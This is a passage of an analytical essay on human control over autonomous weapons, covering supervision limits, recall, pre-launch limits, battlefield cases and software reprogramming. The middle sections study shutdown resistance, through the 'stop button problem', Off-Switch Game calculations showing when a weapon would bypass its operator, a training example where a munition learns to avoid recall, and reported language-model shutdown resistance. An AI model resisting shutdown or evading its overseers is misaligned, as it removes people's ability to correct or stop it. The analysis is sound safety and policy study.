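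One person can direct a large swarm by giving orders to groups of drones, but can't check each drone's target that way. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a study from a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 ground and air robots in an urban setting. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) puts the number of things a person can keep in view at once at seven, give or take two. Group orders get round that limit because the supervisor can, for example, tell 20 drones to search a district with a single order.

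By the formula, one person can supervise 100 weapons only if each is safe to ignore for about 20 minutes at a time. If a check takes 12 seconds, as understanding and deciding did in the time budget, a fan-out of 100 needs a neglect time of 99 × 12 seconds. A very high fan-out therefore suggests that the weapons can operate with little supervision, which is reassuring only if they make no mistakes.

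Suppose each of the 100 drones attacks once an hour, at random. There would be an attack every 36 seconds on average, and checking them all would take only 20 minutes of the operator's hour. But because the attacks are random, some would come close together. The chance that an attack begins less than ten seconds after the previous one is 1 − e^(−10/36), or about 24%. With 20 seconds to stop each attack, the operator would have too little time for roughly a quarter of them. The share would be higher for a real swarm, because its main advantage is that it can attack from many directions at once. Armed forces could add supervisors or make the drones attack one at a time, but either would make a swarm less attractive.

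### What stopping takes

Even if the operator notices the mistake and sends the order to stop in time, the weapon still has to receive the order, authenticate it and act on it in its current mode. It also needs a safe way to stop. A gun can stop firing almost at once, but the shells already in the air will still land. An interceptor has to steer away or destroy itself, and the debris will fall. A diving munition needs enough height and power to pull out, then enough fuel to circle, fly home or reach empty ground, and its warhead must not explode when it lands.

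*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical paper about AI systems in general, makes the related point that the right way to shut down may depend on the circumstances. Engineers therefore have to decide what "stop" means at every stage of an attack and test each case, because a test on the ground would not show that the weapon stops at any other stage.

All this makes a weapon more expensive and reduces its performance. CNAS describes LOCAAS, an American munition designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers over an area of 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders worried that it might attack the wrong targets. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have made each munition more expensive and given the enemy something new to attack. American policy did not strictly require one. CNAS points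 out that the Pentagon's directive does not require a human in or on the loop, and leaves senior officials to approve or reject new uses of autonomy.

### The stop button problem

So far, weapons have failed to stop because a part was missing or the design was bad. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) warn diplomats in Geneva about another cause, the "stop button problem", in which an AI system resists shutdown because it treats the order as interference with its mission. In their example, commanders try to recall a unit after a crisis has calmed down, but the unit carries on because its software treats the recall as contradicting its objective to "defend at all costs".

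The reasoning behind this comes from research on AI in general. A machine that pursues an objective may avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct, if it calculates that it will not achieve the objective once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is "dead".

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when such a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot has thought of an action and has three options. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how good or bad the action would be. Being switched off has a value of zero.

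Suppose the action is a strike. With probability 0.8 the target is what it seems, and the strike is worth +10. With probability 0.2 it is a mistake worth −20. Striking at once has an expected value of

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If the weapon waits for a person who never makes mistakes, that person allows every good strike and stops every bad one:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Waiting is worth four points more than striking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, if the human is perfectly rational, a robot of this kind never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better if it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot information it lacks, so the off switch helps it reach its goal.

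Now let the person make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the strike is good or bad. The person allows a good strike with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e.

| Operator's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of striking at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 4 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 4 |
| 33.3% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |

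Waiting is no longer worthwhile once the error rate rises above one third. A weapon built to maximise this value would then bypass its operator, and it would calculate that doing so served the operator's interests.

The threshold falls as the weapon becomes more confident. If it estimates a 0.95 chance of a good strike, striking at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, where e is the operator's error rate, so waiting is worthwhile only if the operator errs less than about 9.5% of the time. A weapon that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting for an operator who ever errs. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

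This result is troubling for supervised weapons because tired or overloaded operators make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly consider a human who errs when little is at stake, but the Patriot crews erred when lives depended on the decision. Designers could make a weapon less certain of its objective, but a weapon that is too uncertain becomes ineffective.

Later work has found more ways for the result to fail. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the machine each know things the other does not, and the machine's best policy may sometimes be to bypass even a perfectly rational human. A supervised weapon is often in this position, because its seeker detects things the operator cannot see and the operator has heard news the seeker cannot detect. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the criticism that a machine with mistaken assumptions about the human's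 values or rationality may still refuse correction. The original paper also acknowledges that a machine with another way to get the information it needs might disable the switch first and decide afterwards.

The biggest limitation is the robot's goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result applies only to a robot that is already trying to do what is best for the human, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. A weapon whose only objective is to destroy radars gains nothing toward that objective from learning that its commander has changed their mind.

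### Would a weapon resist?

Present weapons do not reason about being switched off, which is a strong objection to applying any of this to them. The software of a radar-hunting munition does not represent a recall order as an obstacle or plan to avoid one. When such a weapon fails to stop, the likely explanations are a broken radio, a programming error or a designer's decision to make it ignore orders after lock-on. Colijn and Podar's scenario does not realistically describe how these weapons fail, and testing the recall function will do more good than analysing them with game theory.

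The objection would no longer apply to a weapon whose software planned many steps ahead towards an objective, considered how an operator's orders affected its chances of success, and could affect whether those orders arrived or worked. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), have already found experimentally that unfinished tasks can lead some advanced language models to resist shutdown.

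A weapon might escape its operator's control even without explicitly planning to. Suppose engineers train a munition's software in simulation, giving it one point for each target hit and nothing for a mission that ends in recall. The simulated commander sends a recall in a fifth of the missions. One route crosses open ground, where the radio works, and scores 80 points in 100 missions. Another runs behind hills that block the radio, so no recall arrives, and it scores 100. Training will favour the second route. The munition will have learned to fly where its operator cannot stop it, even though nobody programmed it to avoid recall and its software may contain no representation of recall.

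The engineers could correct this by giving points for obeying a recall, but too many points would create the opposite problem. If a recall scored more than a typical attack, the software might learn to provoke recalls, for instance by flying towards civilians. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses a version of the shutdown problem from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. For this reason, he requires a machine to shut down when someone presses the button, and neither to prevent nor to cause the press.

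A simpler precaution is a stop mechanism that the guidance software cannot override. A separate receiver could cut power to the fuze as soon as it got a recall order, but the signal would still not reach a munition behind the hills. A circuit that disarmed the warhead whenever it lost the signal would solve this, but an enemy could then disarm the warhead by jamming the signal.

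## Control by limits set before launch

A munition behind hills or close to an enemy jammer cannot receive an approval or a recall. If its software can choose targets, any control people have over it then comes from limits they set before launch. These limits cover what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times, and what it does when it loses its radio link.

Jamming has made this urgent. A jammer near the target broadcasts noise on the operator's frequency, and it becomes more effective as the drone approaches, because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose the operator is 20 kilometres from the drone, the jammer is one kilometre from it, and both transmit with the same power. In open air, the jammer's signal is 400 times as strong as the operator's at the drone. The link is therefore most likely to fail near the end of the flight, when the operator would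 have to approve the target or call off the attack.

Engineers respond by making drones do more by themselves. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports that Russia's long-range Geran drones can find their way by comparing the ground with stored images, so they depend less on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam. People still choose the target. Other drones keep steering at a target after an operator has picked it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that until recently this was the only large-scale use of machine vision in the war in Ukraine. Both sides are now experimenting with software that also picks the target.

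### What each limit rules out

Before launch, a commander faces a range of possible strikes, each on a particular object at a particular place and time. Limits remove some of these strikes. Boulanin and colleagues describe most of the limits below, and the Geneva experts' draft contains similar ones.

The target profile determines which objects can trigger an attack. A profile that matches only the signal of one military radar excludes people, cars and houses, but a profile for lorries includes many that civilians drive. Boulanin and colleagues consider profiles high-risk when the targets are hard to describe in technical terms or can quickly gain or lose legal protection. Programmers can add a list of schools and hospitals that the weapon must not strike, but errors in the underlying map carry over to the list. An outdated database entry reportedly caused the strike on the school in Minab.

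A limit on area confines the weapon to places the commander knows something about. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone that picked and bombed its own target relied on a map people had drawn. An area limit works only if the drone can locate itself accurately. Suppose jamming cuts off its satellite signal and it estimates its position from speed and heading, with an error of 5% of the distance flown. After half an hour at 100 kilometres an hour, it could be 2.5 kilometres outside its area while its software still places it inside.

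Limiting how long the weapon can operate makes it less likely that the commander's information will be out of date when it strikes. A road the commander has just seen empty is more likely to be empty five minutes later than that evening. A timer is also hard to jam because it needs no outside signal.

Limiting the number of engagements caps the damage if the other limits fail. A munition with one warhead can make only one mistaken strike, but a drone with four bombs can make the same mistake four times. Fifty drones with the same faulty target profile can make it fifty times or more, because their errors share a cause.

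Finally, someone has to decide what the weapon does if its communication link fails. It could fly home, destroy itself, circle without attacking, finish an attack that the operator has already approved, or begin choosing targets. If it begins choosing targets, an enemy can make a weapon that normally waits for approval autonomous by jamming the link. Having the weapon fly home avoids this, but it also lets anyone with a jammer protect a target. Armies that face heavy jamming therefore have a strong reason to let the attack continue.

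### Ten minutes at sea, six hours over a town

Suppose a munition searches for a type of radar that the enemy mounts on both patrol boats and lorries. One commander sends it over 25 square kilometres of open sea for ten minutes, while another sends it over a port town of the same size for six hours. Reconnaissance has just shown that nothing civilian in either area matches the target profile, but something that does, such as a merchant ship with a similar radar, might arrive later.

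Let r be the number of these false matches that appear per square kilometre per hour, A the area in square kilometres and T the duration in hours. If they appear at random and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one during the search is

1 − e^(−rAT).

If one appears every 50 hours in the patch of sea and every four hours in the town, rA is 0.02 per hour at sea and 0.25 per hour in the town.

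| | Search of 10 minutes | Search of 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0.3% | 11% |
| Town | 4% | 78% |

A narrower profile reduces r, a tighter boundary reduces A and a shorter timer reduces T. Halving any of them halves the expected number of false matches. A commander who would accept a 1% chance of the munition meeting a false match could let it search the sea for half an hour, but the town for less than two and a half minutes. The chance of hitting a false match may be lower, because the munition might find a real enemy radar first.

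The rates are invented, and a real commander would have to estimate them. A navy that watches the shipping in a patch of sea can estimate them fairly well. In a town the commander may be guessing, and if the true rate is four times the estimate, even the ten-minute search has a 15% chance of encountering a false match.

Correct matches can also be disastrous, because the munition will hit an enemy lorry with the right radar wherever it has parked in the town. In a town with 3,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, about 94 people live within 100 metres of an average point. The commander would have to decide before launch whether the strike would be proportionate in every street where the lorry might stop, at any time in the next six hours.

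People can also change the surroundings to suit the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues give the examples of a navy declaring and enforcing an exclusion zone for civilian ships, and of barriers and warning signs on land. They accept that this is difficult in populated areas and that it does not remove the duty to judge whether an attack is lawful.

### The case for calling this control

McFarland's 2018 guest post on the ICRC's blog, "Autonomous control is human control", treats software as a means of human control, including control by a commander. It argues that someone who activates the weapon knows an attack may follow, so the decision to attack is still a human one, though its scope may change. The commander may make "broader, more policy-like decisions" instead of picking each target, and leave the software to apply them. For McFarland, meaningful human control is whatever combination of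 human and technical measures keeps an operation within the commander's intent and the law, and it may not require a person in or on the loop.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* reaches a similar position by following a weapon from the laboratory to the battlefield. Designers exercise judgement when they choose training data and build the interface, commanders when they restrict the area, targets and time, and operators when they guide or stop the weapon. Operators have in some ways the least control because they get tired, overloaded and too trusting, so a commander's limits can matter more than a last-minute intervention.

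The Tornado shootdown supports this view. If Patriot had used the tighter criteria that the British inquiry wanted, its computer might never have shown the crew a threat. Limits set in advance are also unaffected by a crew's boredom or panic.

The usual reply is that a person who sets a target profile has judged a kind of object, not the particular object the weapon eventually hits. One reader commented under McFarland's post that a programmer's decision about software may not correspond to the finding that a particular object is a military objective. This objection is right within limits. The order "Attack any radar of this type in this area tonight" may be sensible, but it doesn't account for a radar whose crew surrendered an hour before the attack, because the person who gave the order could not have known about the surrender.

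Boulanin and colleagues give weight to advance limits, but only if the right people set them. They argue that nothing designers and planners do earlier can replace measures at the point of use, which let the user judge a specific attack. A boundary that a commander draws for a particular attack therefore matters more than a restriction the manufacturer built in years earlier. The researchers also want the user to have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and real influence over how it functions in that attack. The commander of the ten-minute search at sea could plausibly claim both, while the commander of the six-hour search over the town could claim neither.

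SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, lists among an attacker's precautions the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. This duty causes a further problem for long searches, because the operator can't learn anything more from the weapon or cancel the attack after the link fails. The law also requires care in choosing the means of attack, and the commander chose a weapon and a duration that made cancelling impossible. It is therefore a poor defence of a six-hour search to argue that the duty never arises because the link has failed, much as it hardly arises during the 40 seconds of a shell's flight.

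### Command without contact

*Meaningful human command* shifts the question from control to command. Command means having the authority to give orders and bearing responsibility for them. It does not require constant contact, so an admiral still commands a submarine that is out of radio range.

Devitt proposes that before an autonomous weapon goes out of contact, its commander should approve an "advance control directive". A team of commanders, lawyers, engineers and other experts would first run the mission in simulation, slowing it down for a fast weapon or speeding it up for a slow one until people could follow the weapon's decisions. The directive would then record what the weapon can do, which terrain and weather it suits, which missions it may carry out, how much risk the commander accepts and who is responsible for what. Devitt claims only that a justified autonomous weapon should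 have such a directive, not that any particular weapon is justified. A commander who received partial or misleading information could not take moral responsibility by signing the directive.

Devitt models limits set before launch on the advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Devitt concedes that these directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely follows the course people planned for, and warns armed forces to take that evidence seriously. Devitt suggests that directives might work better for machines, because people can restrict what a machine does and it will not depart from its authorised actions. But when a patient's directive is outdated, a doctor can ask a relative what the patient would have wanted, and nobody can do the equivalent for a munition that has lost its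 communications link.

Human subordinates can also depart from a bad plan. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. The alternative is to tell officers what to achieve and let them work out how, relying on their judgement when circumstances change. Unlike the submarine's captain, the munition cannot exercise that judgement. Command can therefore determine who is accountable for an attack, but it gives the commander no power over the munition beyond the limits already set.

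Tight limits mainly help with prediction, one of the six conditions for full control. The weapon can also comply in a reduced sense if its software keeps to them. A weapon with no radio may meet the exclusivity condition better than a remotely piloted drone because an enemy has no link to take over. But the operator cannot observe it or command it in time, so even carefully set limits do not put it under full control.

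### The evidence from real weapons

Showing that a weapon can choose its own targets is much easier than showing that it did so in a particular attack. Israel's Harpy is the clearest example of the capability because it is designed to find and attack radars by itself. Its main limit is its target type. Ordinary cars and people on foot do not emit military radar signals, but they may be next to something that does, so the commander still has to restrict the area and time of the attack. The Harpy's long service does not show how well commanders have done this.

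The evidence about the Kargu-2 in Libya is thin. The 2021 UN report describes attacks on supply convoys and retreating forces without a data connection. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that the weapon was fully autonomous and says that a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes in full. Both accounts could be accurate. An operator might have picked a convoy before the connection failed, leaving the drone to finish the attack, or forces in Libya may not have used the drone as STM says it should be used. Without knowing the target profile, area and duration those forces set, outsiders cannot tell how much control anyone had.

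Operation Spiderweb is better evidence of human approval than of autonomous attack, because the operators picked the final target groups. Just Security reports that the drones could rank targets, so software may have determined which aircraft in a group to hit. Even so, the operators had limited the choice to targets they had seen on military airfields.

Claims about Russia's V2U drone come from Ukrainian intelligence, which has good access to wreckage but also an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. It reported that Russia deployed the drone in February 2025. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 study by AIN with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, states as fact that Russian drones and missiles can lock on to targets and keep steering after the link fails. But it attributes to Ukrainian intelligence the claim that some can search for and choose targets themselves.

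Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that in the Ukrainian test *New Scientist* reported in June 2026, ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described the method: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If that is accurate, the attack relied almost entirely on the boundary of the area to separate lawful targets from unlawful ones. A Ukrainian retelling by Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, adds that the drones lost contact with their operator on entering the area and then searched for targets alone. Both accounts rely on a drone maker's word, so they are weak evidence of what happened.

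Somebody decided where to send the drones, and existing law already required that person to take precautions to protect any civilians there. This counts against Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument that international law, which governs human decisions, fails to capture attacks like this.

The most detailed evidence of an autonomous attack comes from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where a small Russian drone killed three civilians on 6 July 2026. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), its operators sent it to a filling station, where software trained to recognise propane tanks chose the final target. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the attack the first documented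 case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

Meduza reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The data was not encrypted, so they could read the stored images of the terrain and the kinds of target in the code. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its hardware.

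The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody could have approved or stopped an attack, and the code is good evidence that the software looked for targets by type. The computer alone proves little, since it costs a few hundred dollars and is made for many kinds of robots. It is less certain that all this evidence applies to the drone that killed the three people, because *The New York Times* did not show that drone's wreckage, and Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) says that Ukraine analysed chips from drones that had not exploded. Apart from Nvidia's confirmation and the reporters' own photographs of two other drones, nearly all the evidence comes from the Ukrainian side.

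If the Ukrainian account is right, the operators had set a narrow area and a specific target type before launch, and the drone stayed close to both. A pilot with a working video link might have hit the same building. But the operators had aimed the drone at a filling station in a city, and limits can protect civilians only if the people who set them are trying to. The target type was also stored as data on a cheap computer, so the operators could change it before the next launch.

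## Why reprogrammability complicates control

A weapon that stores its target type as data, like the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, is reprogrammable. People can change its behaviour by changing its software, settings or trained model, without altering its hardware. Armies need to be able to do this to correct errors in how their weapons behave, but it also gives other people a way to change those weapons, often without leaving a visible mark.

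### Six layers of software

Reprogramming can mean anything from switching off an option to replacing every line of code. A typical loitering munition has about six layers that somebody could change, although manufacturers divide and name them differently.

| Layer | What it holds | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Options the designers built in | Stop waiting for approval before an attack |
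| Mission data | Search area, route, time limit, protected sites | Move the search area ten kilometres west |
| Target profile | The description of what to attack | Add a second type of radar |
| Trained model | The numbers that software uses to turn an image into a label | Retrain it on pictures of a new enemy vehicle |
| Control code | Instructions for what to do after a match | Ignore recall orders after lock-on |
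| Firmware | Basic software that starts the computer and runs the radio, motors and fuze | Remove the maker's limit on altitude |

A change in one layer can disable a safeguard in another. The approval setting works only if the control code checks it, and the control code runs only if the firmware loads it. An army that protects the settings but not the firmware therefore gains little security. Replacing the trained model can also change what a weapon attacks, even if the target profile stays the same. If the profile contains the label "lorry" and a new model gives that label to buses, the weapon will attack buses.

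Englert and colleagues' scale of external control runs from an on/off switch, through changing parameters or objectives, to complete reprogramming. It was part of a scheme under which an authority would have to approve each type of intelligent machine. Settings, mission data and target profiles belong to the middle level, and control code and firmware to the highest. A trained model is harder to place, because retraining it leaves the code unchanged but can change the weapon's targets as thoroughly as new code would.

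An intruder who seizes the controls gains the same power over a weapon that its level of reprogrammability gives the operators. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) warned in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, that an enemy might exploit even a kill switch. An intruder with only an on/off switch can ground a fleet of drones. One who can change parameters can send them to the wrong place, and one who can reprogram them completely can turn them on their owners. A designer can limit that damage by giving operators less power, but then operators can correct less when something goes wrong.

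### Approval as a setting

If a munition needs human approval to attack, its software pauses after finding a match. A designer can put a human in, on or out of the loop by changing one setting for that pause: wait for a "yes", wait 20 seconds for a "no", or don't wait. Someone who later cut the 20 seconds to one would leave the operator formally on the loop but with too little time to object.

Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself but reportedly attacks only with an operator's approval. Just Security attributes this restriction to both the drone's design and its users' operating procedures, so it is unclear whether the control code enforces it. If only a procedure does, a commander could drop the restriction with an order, whereas removing it from the code might take the manufacturer's help.

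Exports raise the same problem. Nicholas Marsh of the Peace Research Institute Oslo told a conference in Brussels that autonomous weapons differ from the previous generation in their software, FlightGlobal reported. A country could therefore legally import non-autonomous drones and make them autonomous after delivery. Inspectors can count aircraft, but Marsh expected governments to keep the code secret because it would reveal the weapon's technical specifications.

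FlightGlobal's report went further, stating that existing loitering munitions and experimental combat aircraft would need only a software change. That is plausible for an aircraft that already has good sensors and a powerful computer. A cheap drone that only sends video to its pilot would also need a computer that can recognise targets, as the Russian drones have.

Designers can make human approval harder to remove by building it into the hardware instead of the software. For example, they could add a circuit that arms the warhead only when it receives a coded signal from the operator. A buyer would then have to rebuild the weapon to make it autonomous. But armies that expect jamming may not want a drone that cannot attack without a link to its operator.

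### Correction and security

Full control seems both to require reprogrammability and to be impossible with it. The argument runs as follows:

- Operators fully control a weapon only if they can correct it when it behaves wrongly.
- They can correct it only if it is reprogrammable.
- Anyone who gains access to a reprogrammable weapon can change it.
- Operators can never be certain that nobody else will gain access.
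- Operators who can correct a weapon therefore cannot be certain that it meets the conditions of exclusivity and persistence.

If every premise is true, nobody can fully control a weapon that runs on software. Full control requires the ability to correct the weapon, but people who have that ability cannot prevent others from accessing its software.

Full control may not require the ability to correct a weapon's software. Correction is not among the six conditions, and an operator who can watch, predict and stop a drone with fixed software may fully control it for an hour's flight. Correction matters over longer periods. Lin and colleagues point out that a military robot may run on millions of lines of code, and no test can cover every situation the robot will meet. Makers of ordinary software let users find the remaining errors and then issue patches, but an error in a weapon may kill somebody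 before anyone finds it.

A weapon can also become less accurate while its software stays the same. Colijn and Podar explain that this happens to a trained model when the battlefield stops resembling its training data, for instance because an army has changed its uniforms. The owners could withdraw the weapon instead of correcting it, so the need for correction applies only to weapons that armies want to keep using, but that is nearly all of them.

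Correcting a weapon rarely takes complete reprogramming. For instance, the British inquiry wanted tighter criteria for Patriot, which meant changing data. Engineers can also correct a weapon by replacing a memory chip at a depot, though strictly speaking this is not reprogramming, because it changes the hardware.

Even a narrow power to correct a weapon can do harm, because anyone who can tighten Patriot's criteria can normally loosen them too. A designer could prevent this by letting crews in the field only narrow the limits, for example by shortening a timer, shrinking a search area or deleting a target type. They would have to send the weapon to a depot to widen anything. An intruder with the crew's powers could then at most narrow the limits until the weapon attacked nothing. That would be a fairly safe failure in a munition that hunts radars, but a ship could be sunk if its missile defences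 failed this way.

Access to the weapon is not necessarily enough to reprogram it, because designers can also require proof of authority. Operators can never be certain of keeping others out, but they can't be certain that nobody will steal a rifle either. If full control required certainty, nobody would fully control anything. It is more useful to ask how hard it is to get in and how much an intruder would gain.

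Losing control of weapon software looks worse than losing a rifle. A thief who steals a rifle has one rifle, but someone who takes over the computer that distributes software updates may be able to change every weapon that receives them. Englert and colleagues imagine a future in which attackers have tampered with the control software of self-driving vehicles and entire convoys crash for no apparent reason.

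### Locks and their costs

The main protection against unauthorised changes is a digital signature. The manufacturer keeps a long secret number, the private key, and uses it to compute a signature for each update. Every weapon carries a matching public key, which it uses to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the update since it was signed. The weapon installs nothing that fails the check. Englert and colleagues explain that anyone can use the public key to verify a signature but not to forge one.

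A signature proves who approved an update, but not that the update works properly, so a weapon will install a faulty update if the manufacturer has signed it. It may also accept an old version with a known weakness, because the signature on that version is still valid. Engineers can program the weapon to refuse older versions, but then its operators can't go back when a new version turns out to be worse. If someone steals the private key, every weapon will accept the thief's updates until the owner replaces its public key.

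Hardware locks keep out remote intruders, but they also slow repairs. For example, the memory might accept changes only while a technician holds down a switch inside the casing. If an army has 2,000 munitions and each update takes 20 minutes by hand, the job takes about 667 hours, or about 33 hours for 20 technicians working without breaks. An update by radio might reach all 2,000 in minutes. Each munition has to stay on the ground or fly with the fault until a technician reaches it.

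A switch inside the casing won't stop an enemy who has captured the weapon. Lin and colleagues note that an enemy may be able to trap a robot and recover it intact, whereas tanks and aircraft usually suffer heavy damage before capture. A robot that could defend itself would be harder to catch, but Lin and colleagues see a conflict with protecting civilians, who are safer if a robot holds its fire when in doubt.

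An army can also divide the authority to approve changes. Suppose three officers each hold a key. Each key has a 1% chance of being used to sign a malicious update, because someone has bribed or deceived the officer or stolen the key. Each officer also has a 10% chance of being out of reach when an urgent repair is ready. If the officers' failures are independent, the chances are as follows.

| Signatures required | Weapon accepts a malicious update | Urgent repair has to wait |
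|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27.1% |

Requiring two signatures looks like the best compromise because it makes a malicious update about 100 times less likely than requiring one and delays few repairs. But the officers' failures may not be independent. A single forged test report could deceive all three if they all rely on it, and one broken cable could cut them all off if they work in the same headquarters.

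Protections against reprogramming also work only if they are used. In October 2018 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that testers with relatively simple tools had taken control of American weapon systems still in development and had largely gone unnoticed, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. Officials running the weapons programmes believed their systems were secure and dismissed some results as unrealistic. AFCEA's *GAO*, a summary by an association for military communications, adds that one two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. These tests are too old to show how secure American weapons are now, but they show that the people responsible for a weapon may be badly wrong about who can get into it.

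One of the systems tested kept out remote users "but not insiders and near-siders". Insiders are the hardest people to lock out, because someone has to be able to change the programming. Lin and colleagues compare a rogue officer who overrides a robot's programming to one who takes control of nuclear weapons, and find no danger unique to robots. They may be right that armies can handle both in similar ways, by choosing officers carefully and requiring several people to agree. But robots are likely to be updated more often than nuclear warheads, and each update gives an insider another chance to make an unauthorized change.

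A weapon can allow corrections and still reject most unauthorised changes. Whether only authorised people can change it then depends on keys, depots and officers that its operator may never see.

### An owner under wartime pressure

Signatures and locks do not stop the owner from reprogramming the weapon, because the owner holds the keys. The best-known example of what an owner might do is a reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) says the drones switched to a "Terminator mode" for the attack, though Kyiv has not confirmed this.

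If the account is accurate, the drones already had an autonomous attack mode. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the rules of Ukraine's defence ministry, as of August 2026, prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stage. The ministry may not have had the same rules in mid-2024, so the test does not prove that anyone broke them. But the rules work only if people are willing to leave the mode switched off. At the event where the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described the test, officials said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

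Small Wars Journal's article argues that military institutions are badly prepared for weapons that change through software updates. They write rules for equipment, buy it and maintain it on the assumption that it will stay much the same, but an update a week after delivery could greatly expand what a weapon can do. Commanders might then start treating the removal of people from the loop as a practical necessity before anyone more senior has approved it.

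In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that battlefield incentives will push aside human decisions about proportionate force and civilian safety. An academic cited by Tom's Hardware concluded, by contrast, that the 2024 test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. That conclusion is a guess, since Ukraine may have had legal or diplomatic reasons for not repeating the test, or may have repeated it in secret.

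A change of mode is also hard to prove afterwards. According to the Small Wars Journal article, weapons with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video recordings. Englert and colleagues want each machine to keep a log and sign the entries with its own key, so that nobody could rewrite them later. This would help with a drone that returns, but a munition that explodes on its target will usually destroy its log unless it has already sent a copy. The drones in the Ukrainian test had no link to send one.

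### A later owner

Buyers may remove the restrictions a manufacturer builds into its product. For example, the Chinese company DJI opposes military use of its civilian drones and has stopped selling them to Russia and Ukraine, but both armies get them through third parties. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* describes Russian firmware called 1001 that removes the manufacturer's flight limits, makes certain DJI models more resistant to false GPS signals and lets them use larger batteries. Its developers claim to have installed it on about 200,000 drones.

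Even if the developers have exaggerated the number, this is strong evidence that determined users can remove restrictions that exist only in software. It is weaker evidence about autonomy. The 1001 firmware makes a drone more useful in war, but The Record does not mention any function for choosing targets.

There is no public record of a buyer making an imported weapon autonomous by changing its software. The disputed use of the Kargu-2 in Libya comes closest, but even if the drone attacked without an operator, the Libyan forces may have used a function it already had when they received it.

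### Enemies and suppliers

The 1001 firmware also shows how an enemy might interfere with updates. Its developers send it from a remote server to laptops at drone service centres, which install it. They do not offer it for public download. The Record reports that unidentified hackers broke into the servers, displayed false messages on the laptops and then disabled the system. The developers said that the firmware was intact, but advised operators to disconnect the laptops as a precaution. Distributing the firmware through one channel had helped to limit who could obtain it, but it also allowed one attack to stop the updates everywhere.

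Euromaidan Press' *UK tech is protecting Ukrainian drones from Russian hackers in real-time* mentions a separate break-in that temporarily slowed the updates. The hacker group IT Army of Ukraine claimed responsibility for it in February 2024. The article also relays a *Forbes* warning that attackers could use a similar method to put malicious software on the drones themselves. They could also do this during manufacture or after capturing a drone. No evidence has emerged that either break-in changed how a drone behaved in flight.

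Capturing a drone does not guarantee control of it. Russian forces have found malware on captured Ukrainian drones. According to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes*, it can make a drone useless to them and expose the location of whoever tries to operate it. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* adds that it slows Russian engineers who study captured drones to find ways to defeat them. This helps Ukraine keep enemies from reusing its weapons, but an ally who bought drones from a country known to do this might reasonably wonder whether their software also contained hidden code.

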